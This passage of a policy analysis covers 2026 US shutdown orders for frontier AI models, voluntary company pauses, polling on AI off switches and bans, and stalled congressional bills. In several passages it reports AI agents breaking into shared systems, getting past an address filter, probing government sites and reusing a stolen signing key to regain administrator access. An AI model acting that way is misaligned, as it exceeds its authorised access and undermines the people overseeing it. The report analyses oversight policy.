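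At 5.21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to block access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

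This was an order, although it formally restricted only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials may have made a request first. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, says that they asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both this account and Anthropic's, in which a tester found a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

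### Was the Fable order lawful and necessary?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One is a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, so it fits poorly with an order that also covered Canadians. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

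Both depend on whether using a model counts as exporting it. A customer abroad receives the model's answers but never its weights, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service that export rules did not cover. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, as Rozenshtein notes, which would have been unnecessary if the rules already covered it. The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own models on them, so access gradually transfers the technology. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the order ended.

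The order also probably prevented little harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration of an attack. Shutting down a model reduces risk only to the extent that attackers can't get the same capabilities elsewhere, so if Anthropic is right, the order had almost no benefit. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. Sacks made the much more serious claim that the weakness enabled a working cyber weapon. The letter itself gave no technical details.

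Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said that other departments had not formally reviewed it and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

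More pre-release testing would probably not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic says it worked with the American government, UK AISI and private firms to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that it warned that people would find some ways round them. But there was no agreed standard for how serious a weakness must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The standard would score a technique for getting round safeguards by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it.

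A statutory shutdown power could have supplied such a standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the published evidence about Fable falls far short of that. But if the secretary had issued a provisional order anyway, an 18-day suspension could have ended before a judge could review the reasons for it under the bill. Anthropic had just lost its two best products to a government order, but it still said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

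### The request to limit GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the Fable order, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI confirmed the request on 26 June in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It agreed to a limited preview but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

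CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. The full release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

The official was formally right, because the government cited no legal power over the release and Trump's June executive order rules out a licensing requirement. But Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had sent the letter to Anthropic, also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. Kessler later made the threat behind such requests fairly plain by telling Congress that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers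 did not follow the executive order's process.

The request did less harm to OpenAI than the Fable order did to Anthropic, since no customer lost a product already in use. It may also have done some good, as Altman said his company had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The request's weakness was that it had no published standard, deadline or right of appeal. Warner's bill would have set a deadline, requiring access by 25 May for a release on 9 July.

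On 26 June, the day the preview began, agents in OpenAI's internal tests took control of Artifactory. The government was then discussing which outsiders could use GPT-5.6. Neither the request nor the bill would have directed attention to those tests.

### When companies stopped by themselves

OpenAI interrupted its work several times after the breach. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* a two-week pause in the reward-based training that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

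A second pause followed in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and asked an outside chatbot a question. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI, which did not need anyone else's agreement to resume training, said it would do so once it was confident in its new safeguards.

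Later that month Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This is the year's clearest case of a pre-release test leading a company to hold a model back, and no law required the test or the decision. By early December, however, OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards, so the shelving was closer to a short delay than a lasting restriction.

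Anthropic also paused some work. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) refers to a temporary halt in AI training, but Anthropic's own post of 31 August describes only a halt to outside hacking tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

These pauses are evidence for the voluntary approach, because they delayed valuable products and began sooner than a new law could have. They also fit the simple game about testing described earlier, in which firms take care when carelessness is likely to hurt them. After July, another escape would have brought OpenAI lawsuits, hearings and perhaps an order like Anthropic's. In late June, before any public scandal, OpenAI staff saw agents attack a shared system but let the test continue. Voluntary restraint may therefore work best just after an incident and weaken as people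 forget it.

### How long it took to act

| Case | First sign or event | Stop or restriction | Who decided | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 26 May, staff see unauthorised internet access | 20 July, 55 days later | OpenAI | Its own |
| Anthropic's tests | April, first break-in | None; found in a review about three months later | Nobody | None |
| UK AISI's tests | 25 July, first unauthorised activity | Within about three days | UK AISI | Its own |
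| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, release | 12 June, three days later | Commerce Department | Export controls |
| GPT-5.6 | Before release | 26 June, limited preview | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | 20 September, agent gets past a filter | That run at once; other work by 25 September | OpenAI | Its own |

Stopping was quick once somebody decided to do it. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in an evening, and AISI needed about an hour. The long delays occurred when people did not notice an incident or did not recognise how serious it was. This is a reason to put as much effort into monitoring and reporting rules as into shutdown mechanisms.

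Six cases are too few for precise conclusions, and most information about them comes from the companies involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the famous ones may not be typical. Companies that search their records carefully will also look worse than those that do not.

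OpenAI chose the dates covered by the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They took no payment and stand by their findings, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should require outside investigations of serious incidents. Air crash investigations are a good precedent because they do not require the airline's invitation.

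None of the published accounts describes a model that kept running after its developer tried to stop it. In the closest case, OpenAI thought it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, then found another version still in use on 29 July. Stopping a model also does not remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found a stolen signing key and some code that the earlier agents had stored in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A useful shutdown duty would therefore require a developer to list every running version of a model and search for such leftovers before restarting work.

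## What surveys show about public and expert support

In polls, most Americans support an off switch for powerful AI, mandatory testing before release and some limit on superintelligence. But support for banning superintelligence varies sharply with the alternative offered, and few Americans treat AI as a reason to choose one candidate over another.

### Off switches and compulsory tests

The most detailed poll of 2026 comes from the AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours stronger regulation. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through online panels of people who volunteer for surveys (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Eighty-six per cent agreed that "there should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 6 per cent disagreed. Asked to choose between required and voluntary government review before release, 65 per cent chose required and 22 per cent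 chose voluntary.

The off-switch statement includes no drawbacks or opposing view and doesn't specify who would press the switch. Someone who wants companies to keep a switch but would never trust a homeland security secretary with it could still agree. The 86 per cent agreement is therefore good evidence of support for requiring companies to keep a switch, but poor evidence of support for giving officials the power to order a shutdown. Another statement, with which 84 per cent agreed, combines the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" with a call for Congress to deal with it, so anyone who doubted the risk had no good way to answer.

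The question about review is better because it compares two real policies, but it doesn't specify whether officials could block a release. An earlier poll by the same institute, reported in Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*, offered a package that included approval by a government board as well as safety and security standards. In that poll, 73 per cent chose the package and 7 per cent chose no regulation, but these figures don't show how popular the veto was on its own.

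In June, 71 per cent supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, but only 59 per cent supported the testing that the government already does by agreement with companies. The gap seems odd, since people who want compulsory tests would presumably support the existing ones too. The question about existing tests included a warning about government influence over private companies, which may have put some people off. Party loyalty may also have mattered, since 72 per cent of Democrats supported the bill but 56 per cent supported the tests that the Trump administration was running.

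The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a margin of error of 4.2 points. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of about 3.1 points, but the reported margin is larger because weighting reduces the survey's precision to that of a random sample of about 540. Neither margin accounts for ways that people who volunteer for surveys may differ from other voters after weighting. Such differences could shift a result by several points but would be very unlikely to reverse a 43-point lead.

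### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned the best-known poll on the subject. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or not build it until it was proved safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent wanted it built as quickly as possible.

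Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the two answers separately. Thirty per cent of adults chose "never", which amounts to support for a permanent ban like Sanders and Casar's. That leaves about 34 per cent for the conditional answer, and the kind of prohibition in the institute's October 2025 statement has majority support only if both groups are counted.

Respondents had read a description of superhuman AI, including a claim that many researchers expect a rapid jump from expert-level to superhuman systems, perhaps within weeks. They also rated reasons for and against building it, which some seem to have found confusing. Twenty-three per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop the technology. A few may have meant it, but others probably meant that extinction is bad. Among people who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported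 unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular option, so some must have supported both.

The AI Policy Institute's June poll shows how much people's answers depend on the alternative they are offered. The ban it described would make it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, so it was effectively a pause.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
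|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

The AI Policy Institute concludes, probably correctly, that voters were rejecting a lack of rules more than calling for prohibition. But the guardrails in the question were meant to prevent AI from "evading human control", which is the main thing supporters want a ban to achieve. People who came to believe that no guardrail could do that might go back to supporting a ban.

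British results look similar. In January 2025, YouGov polled more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, the campaign group behind the British superintelligence bill. Sixty per cent supported outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. If nobody can prove that a very capable model is safe, the second proposal would also work as a ban.

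There is little sign that the break-ins of 2026 led Americans to favour prohibition. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News, conducted from 16 to 18 September, after the summer's incidents. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely.

### Two figures in circulation

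After the midterm elections, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said without giving sources that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He also said that 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, again without a source.

Gallup conducted the first survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 per cent of adults wanted to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9 per cent wanted the fastest development even if that meant fewer rules. The sponsor had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more credible. But the question covered maintaining rules rather than adding any, and it included data security,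 which people may value for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The survey also dates from 2025, before any of the incidents.

The second figure is harder to trace. The closest match is Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which gives 63 per cent against 2. The 67 may come from converting "roughly two-thirds" into a percentage. The difference hardly matters, because other pollsters have found similar results. YouGov (2026) found 65 per cent against 1 in a poll for the *Economist*, and the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found 64 against 8, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). A Fox News poll, cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 59 against 6. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*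 gives 49 per cent against 2.5 for 2023.

| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 60% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 65% |

The last column leaves out people who were unsure or didn't answer. Almost everyone in the Fox News and AP-NORC polls picked one of the three answers, and those two polls also have the largest shares saying "too slow". The tiny "too slow" shares in the Pew and YouGov polls are therefore partly due to the number of people who expressed no view. In every poll, though, most people who expressed a view think AI is moving too fast.

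People who say AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a kill switch or a ban. The AP-NORC poll found about as much demand for protecting workers as for keeping AI under human control, and a truck driver who fears self-driving trucks might say AI is moving too fast without having thought about superintelligence.

### China, lost benefits and extinction

In 2024 America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked Americans whether they preferred policies for developing AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after telling them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support rose from 19 to 33 per cent, while 50 per cent still preferred limits. The rise is large, but it came straight after a one-sided message that opponents would answer in a real campaign.

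Many people also hold views that are in tension. Most respondents in the CBS poll thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, but still wanted to slow down. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents in the AP-NORC poll called human control highly important, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

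Mentioning lost innovation seems to have less effect. When researchers at the University of Maryland (2025) presented the argument that regulation may harm innovation, respondents were receptive, but majorities in both parties still favoured five regulatory proposals before Congress. In an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, 72 per cent preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. When the question included more detail, support for speeding AI up rose to 15 per cent, while support for slowing it down stayed at 72 per cent.

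Evidence on extinction is less direct. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66 per cent called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and 65 per cent said the same of the concentration of power. Campaigners may therefore gain little by emphasising extinction over the concentration of power. Answers varied much more with people's knowledge of AI than with the danger named. Among those who knew most about what AI can do now, 79 per cent thought extinction a good reason and 75 per cent the concentration of power, compared with 48 per cent for both among those who knew least.

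Public support for preventing superintelligence is older than the recent campaigns. In a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent wanted regulation to prevent it, according to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

### What mattered to voters in November 2026

Voters can support a policy without rewarding the politicians who enact it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer. In it, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely ranked two other problems higher. "Don't care" is a little unfair, since people may worry about a disaster they see no way to prevent.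 In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance over the past year than any other.

Democrats won a big victory in the November midterms, but not because of AI. Most of the roughly 80,000 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The cost of living and government corruption were also major concerns. Wiblin estimates that AI ranked fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash.

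CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, and that large majorities opposed having one built nearby. Most opponents voted Democratic. Most Republicans also opposed a local data centre but still voted for Republican candidates, so the issue did not override party loyalty for many of them.

Local ballots let voters act on the issue without changing party. About 45 measures on data centres appeared across the country and about 33 restrictive ones passed, according to a Tom's Hardware count cited in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). The main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Landes rightly objects to treating these votes as support for a superintelligence ban.

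Still, some of the opposition to data centres is opposition to unregulated AI. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, support for keeping one out fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included rules on AI safety and help for workers.

### AI researchers and open letters

AI researchers are more divided than the public about slowing AI development. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower than the current pace, 27 per cent the current pace and 38 per cent faster.

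The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 30 per cent agreed with halting work aimed at artificial general intelligence until people could fully control it, and 70 per cent disagreed. However, in a Pew survey published in 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, as did 58 per cent of the public.

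These surveys also have weaknesses. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been either more or less willing than others to answer. A halt would also damage researchers' careers, which may have influenced their answers. All three surveys predate the incidents of 2026 and the models behind them, so researchers could well answer differently today.

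An open letter cannot show what share of experts support a policy, however many people sign it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes the 2023 pause letter as signed by over 33,700 "experts", but members of the public could sign it too. Even if only researchers could sign, organisers would count those who agreed but not those who read the letter and declined. A thousand signatures could represent half of a field of 2,000 or 1 per cent of a field of 100,000.

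Hardin (2026), in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, names Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry among the supporters of a prohibition. The scientists' names on such a letter are useful because they show that the idea has serious defenders in the field, whose arguments deserve an answer. Fry's signature may win attention, but it is not evidence of whether superintelligence is dangerous.

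### What a majority can decide

Polls are good evidence about political feasibility. Lawmakers risk little with voters of either party by supporting a shutdown duty or compulsory testing, but a permanent ban is harder to defend. Because voters rank AI low among their concerns, lawmakers may also risk little by doing nothing.

Public opinion should also inform the decision itself, because the calculation used earlier for shutdown orders needs a value for each kind of harm, and the public is entitled to say how much growth or convenience it would give up for safety. But a vote cannot determine the chance of disaster, or whether a switch would work on a model that had copied itself elsewhere. In June 2026, 68 per cent of American adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, according to Gallup (2026). Yet in the Bryson Gillette survey of the previous autumn, fewer than half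 knew that AI can already deceive people, and fewer still knew that it can act to avoid being shut down.

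## Why Congress has so far passed no mandate

Polls suggest that a senator of either party could support a mandatory off switch or mandatory testing at little political risk. Two senators tried to pass such rules in September 2026, but neither attempt reached a vote.

Both asked for unanimous consent, which the Senate uses for most of its routine business, so one objection was enough to stop each. But an objection does not defeat the bill, and the sponsor can ask again the next day.

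In February 2025 the Senate used unanimous consent to pass the Take It Down Act, a bill from Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar that deals with intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the subject's permission. President Trump signed it that May. But the procedure works only if no senator objects, so a bill with overwhelming support could easily fail. If each of 100 senators independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

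### Kennedy and Paul on 16 September

John Kennedy's bill was unlikely to pass from the start. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted three AI bills before Congress, none with a timetable for a vote. The New York Sun reported resistance to Kennedy's bill from both parties. Kennedy threatened to use all his power to slow the Senate down. He could do this by refusing consent to routine business, which can make the chamber spend hours on steps that usually take minutes.

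On the floor, Kennedy argued that people must be able to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety. Rand Paul objected. According to Anews, he said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards against it. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay. He admitted that his bill was imperfect, but said that without it lawmakers would never get off their "ice cold, lazy butts", according to The New York Sun.

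The next day Paul defended his objection, telling reporters it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry and debate the rules first.

Paul has a point, since unanimous consent would have skipped the stage at which experts find mistakes in a bill. Such mistakes are easy to make, as the House shutdown bill shows with its unclear revenue test and its exclusion for "other structured testing". But Kennedy had good reason to distrust another study. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought lawmakers and technology executives together in 2023 to plan AI legislation, and a House task force of 24 members followed. Neither effort led to binding rules for frontier models. Paul chairs the Senate's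 homeland security committee and can call hearings on the subject at any time. As a compromise, he could have offered Kennedy a committee with a fixed deadline and a promised vote on its proposals.

### Would the switch have reached doctors and search engines?

Kennedy described his bill as applying to anyone selling "an advanced AI model", so Paul's objection depends on the meaning of "advanced". Paul would be right to worry if the word had no definition, since a regulator or a court might apply it to almost any modern software, but a definition takes only a line or two. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, uses a training threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Anadolu Agency, the House shutdown bill's threshold is $100 million of computing power and $500 million of revenue, and the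 bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

A program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations would normally fall far below those figures. Search engines are a better example for Paul. Google answers many searches with text from its Gemini models, which probably cost more than $100 million to train, so a shutdown duty could well apply to them. But the switch would only have to stop the model, and people could still search for web pages as they did before Google added generated answers.

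Paul could have made a stronger objection about the effect of a shutdown on a developer's customers. A hospital that depends on another company's frontier model would lose it without having built or controlled any switch. Limiting the duty to the largest developers doesn't help, because they have the most customers who depend on them. The remedy is to require backup arrangements, as the House bill does, and Paul could have asked Kennedy to add that requirement.

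Republican reluctance to legislate was probably a bigger obstacle than Paul's objection. "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything," Kennedy told Fox News, whose report WFMD carried. A day before the exchange, John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no proposal close to getting a vote, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Several senators said that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. Even if no senator had objected, the bill would have gone to the House, whose Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted companies to regulate themselves.

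### Cruz and the 45-day rule

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked Mark Warner's testing bill on 29 September. Like Paul, he used a procedure that lets a single senator block a bill, so the full Senate took no position. Cruz and the administration have treated the race with China as more important than regulation, but if that was why he objected, the reason doesn't fit this bill well.

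Warner's bill would give a federal board access to new models 45 days before release. If American companies were 180 days ahead of their Chinese rivals and the rule delayed every release by the full 45 days, their lead would fall to 135 days. It would not keep shrinking with each new model as long as companies went on training the next one while they waited, which an access requirement would not prevent. The actual delay would usually be shorter, because a company can do its own final checks during the same weeks. A company that already gives officials the full 30 days under Trump's June order would wait at most 15 days more.

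Such a delay could still matter in a very close race, and a federal board would need good security to protect the secrets it learned. Neither problem makes a mandate unworkable, because Congress could, for example, shorten the delay or require testers to use the model on the developer's own servers.

Cruz does not seem to oppose all federal power over AI models. When he objected, he was negotiating a separate bill that might let the government block a release, which Warner's access requirement would not do. As a committee chairman writing his own bill, he had a reason to stop Warner from going around him, whatever he thought of Warner's idea.

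### The case for self-policing

Republican leaders had set out their reasons two weeks earlier. On 15 September, Johnson said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," according to Roll Call. He thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated, and said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. According to the Associated Press, Trump also thinks the industry drives the stock market.

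Johnson's argument about China is a serious objection to a moratorium like Sanders and Casar's pause, which would stop American companies and let Chinese ones continue unless other governments agreed to join. It has little relevance to Kennedy's bill, which would let companies keep building and selling models as fast as they liked, as long as they could turn them off.

His advice that companies should slow down if they want to is also hard to follow. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, and companies that agree to slow down together might break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors to limit output. A law that applied the same rule to every company would solve both problems. Several of the companies' chief executives said in the autumn that governments could play a crucial part in supervising AI.

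Trump is right that the government already has some power. It used export controls to get two Anthropic models withdrawn in June. But the order barred only foreign nationals, according to Tom's Hardware, so a company able to check its users' nationality might have kept the same models running for every American, including any who were misusing them. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into computers, so it is hard to apply to a company whose AI agents broke in without any employee intending it. Neither power requires a company to have a working shutdown switch. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supported the House bill in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, saying that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems.

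Members of the administration have also distrusted the companies that ask for regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, for example by getting lawmakers to set requirements that only large companies can afford. The danger is real, and it is a good reason to exempt small developers and keep companies from writing the tests. But it is a poor reason to let companies police themselves, because companies that would twist a public law to their advantage could do so more easily with rules they write themselves.

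Democrats have mostly answered that industry can't be trusted to restrain itself. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards". Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts argued in December that the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, showed why Congress had to pass laws. Warren's example is weaker evidence than the summer's break-ins, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and the dispute was over China's access to them. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, made a more general case for acting now, telling the Associated Press that as models grow more powerful, people find it harder to oversee them and understand their behavior.

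Some Republicans want self-regulation first and law later. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out its own rules in something like a Manhattan Project, after which Congress could write some of them into law and punish companies that broke them. The White House accord of 29 September roughly follows that order, because it leaves open turning its steps into law. Hawley would move sooner. He told Roll Call he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally, but wanted a firmer process to make sure the testing continued.

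### Rival bills and rival agencies

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. According to the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced system without taking part and handing over information, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer could still release a model that did badly in the tests. The minimum fine is only about half a per cent of OpenAI's reported daily revenue, but a court could impose more.

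John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader, has been negotiating a stronger bill with Cruz and Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the bill's terms, which came from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still discussing how much power to give the government, and had published no text.

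The draft's duty of care and its power to block releases would serve different purposes. Courts usually enforce a duty of care after an accident, by asking whether the company took reasonable precautions. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would have removed a one in 1,000 chance of $50 billion in damage. It would have prevented $50 million in expected damage, so leaving it out was unreasonable. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to make this calculation in advance. But a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for $50 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it. A power to block releases doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay.

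The draft may cover fewer dangers than it appears to. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those, officials could not use it against a model likely to escape human control, the danger that prompted most of the year's other bills. Klobuchar wants any agreement to require developers to work with government experts who test their models. The negotiators disagreed about who should run those tests, and other sponsors have chosen various agencies.

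| Proposal | Who would be in charge | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Homeland Security Department | Order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Commerce Department | Suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Energy Department | Bar developers that do not comply with the testing programme |
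| Warner's bill | New AI Safety Board | None through the access requirement |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Approve advanced models before deployment |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Not settled | Block the release of unsafe models |

The choice of agency also affects who has power within Congress. Committees oversee particular departments, so putting AI safety in the Commerce Department would give Cruz's committee a large role, while putting it in Homeland Security would give the work to other members. By December, lawmakers had not decided whether to create a new Senate committee for AI.

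With so many versions, most members of Congress may want some kind of mandate without a majority supporting any one bill. If 60 senators want a mandate but split equally among three versions, and each group would rather wait than accept another's, every version gets 20 votes. Nobody has counted senators this way, but Roll Call found that no bill had a critical mass of support.

### Floor or ceiling?

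People who want a federal law disagree most sharply about whether it should preempt state law. A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which stops them. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident, a state could still demand a report within three days under a floor, but its deadline would have no effect under a ceiling.

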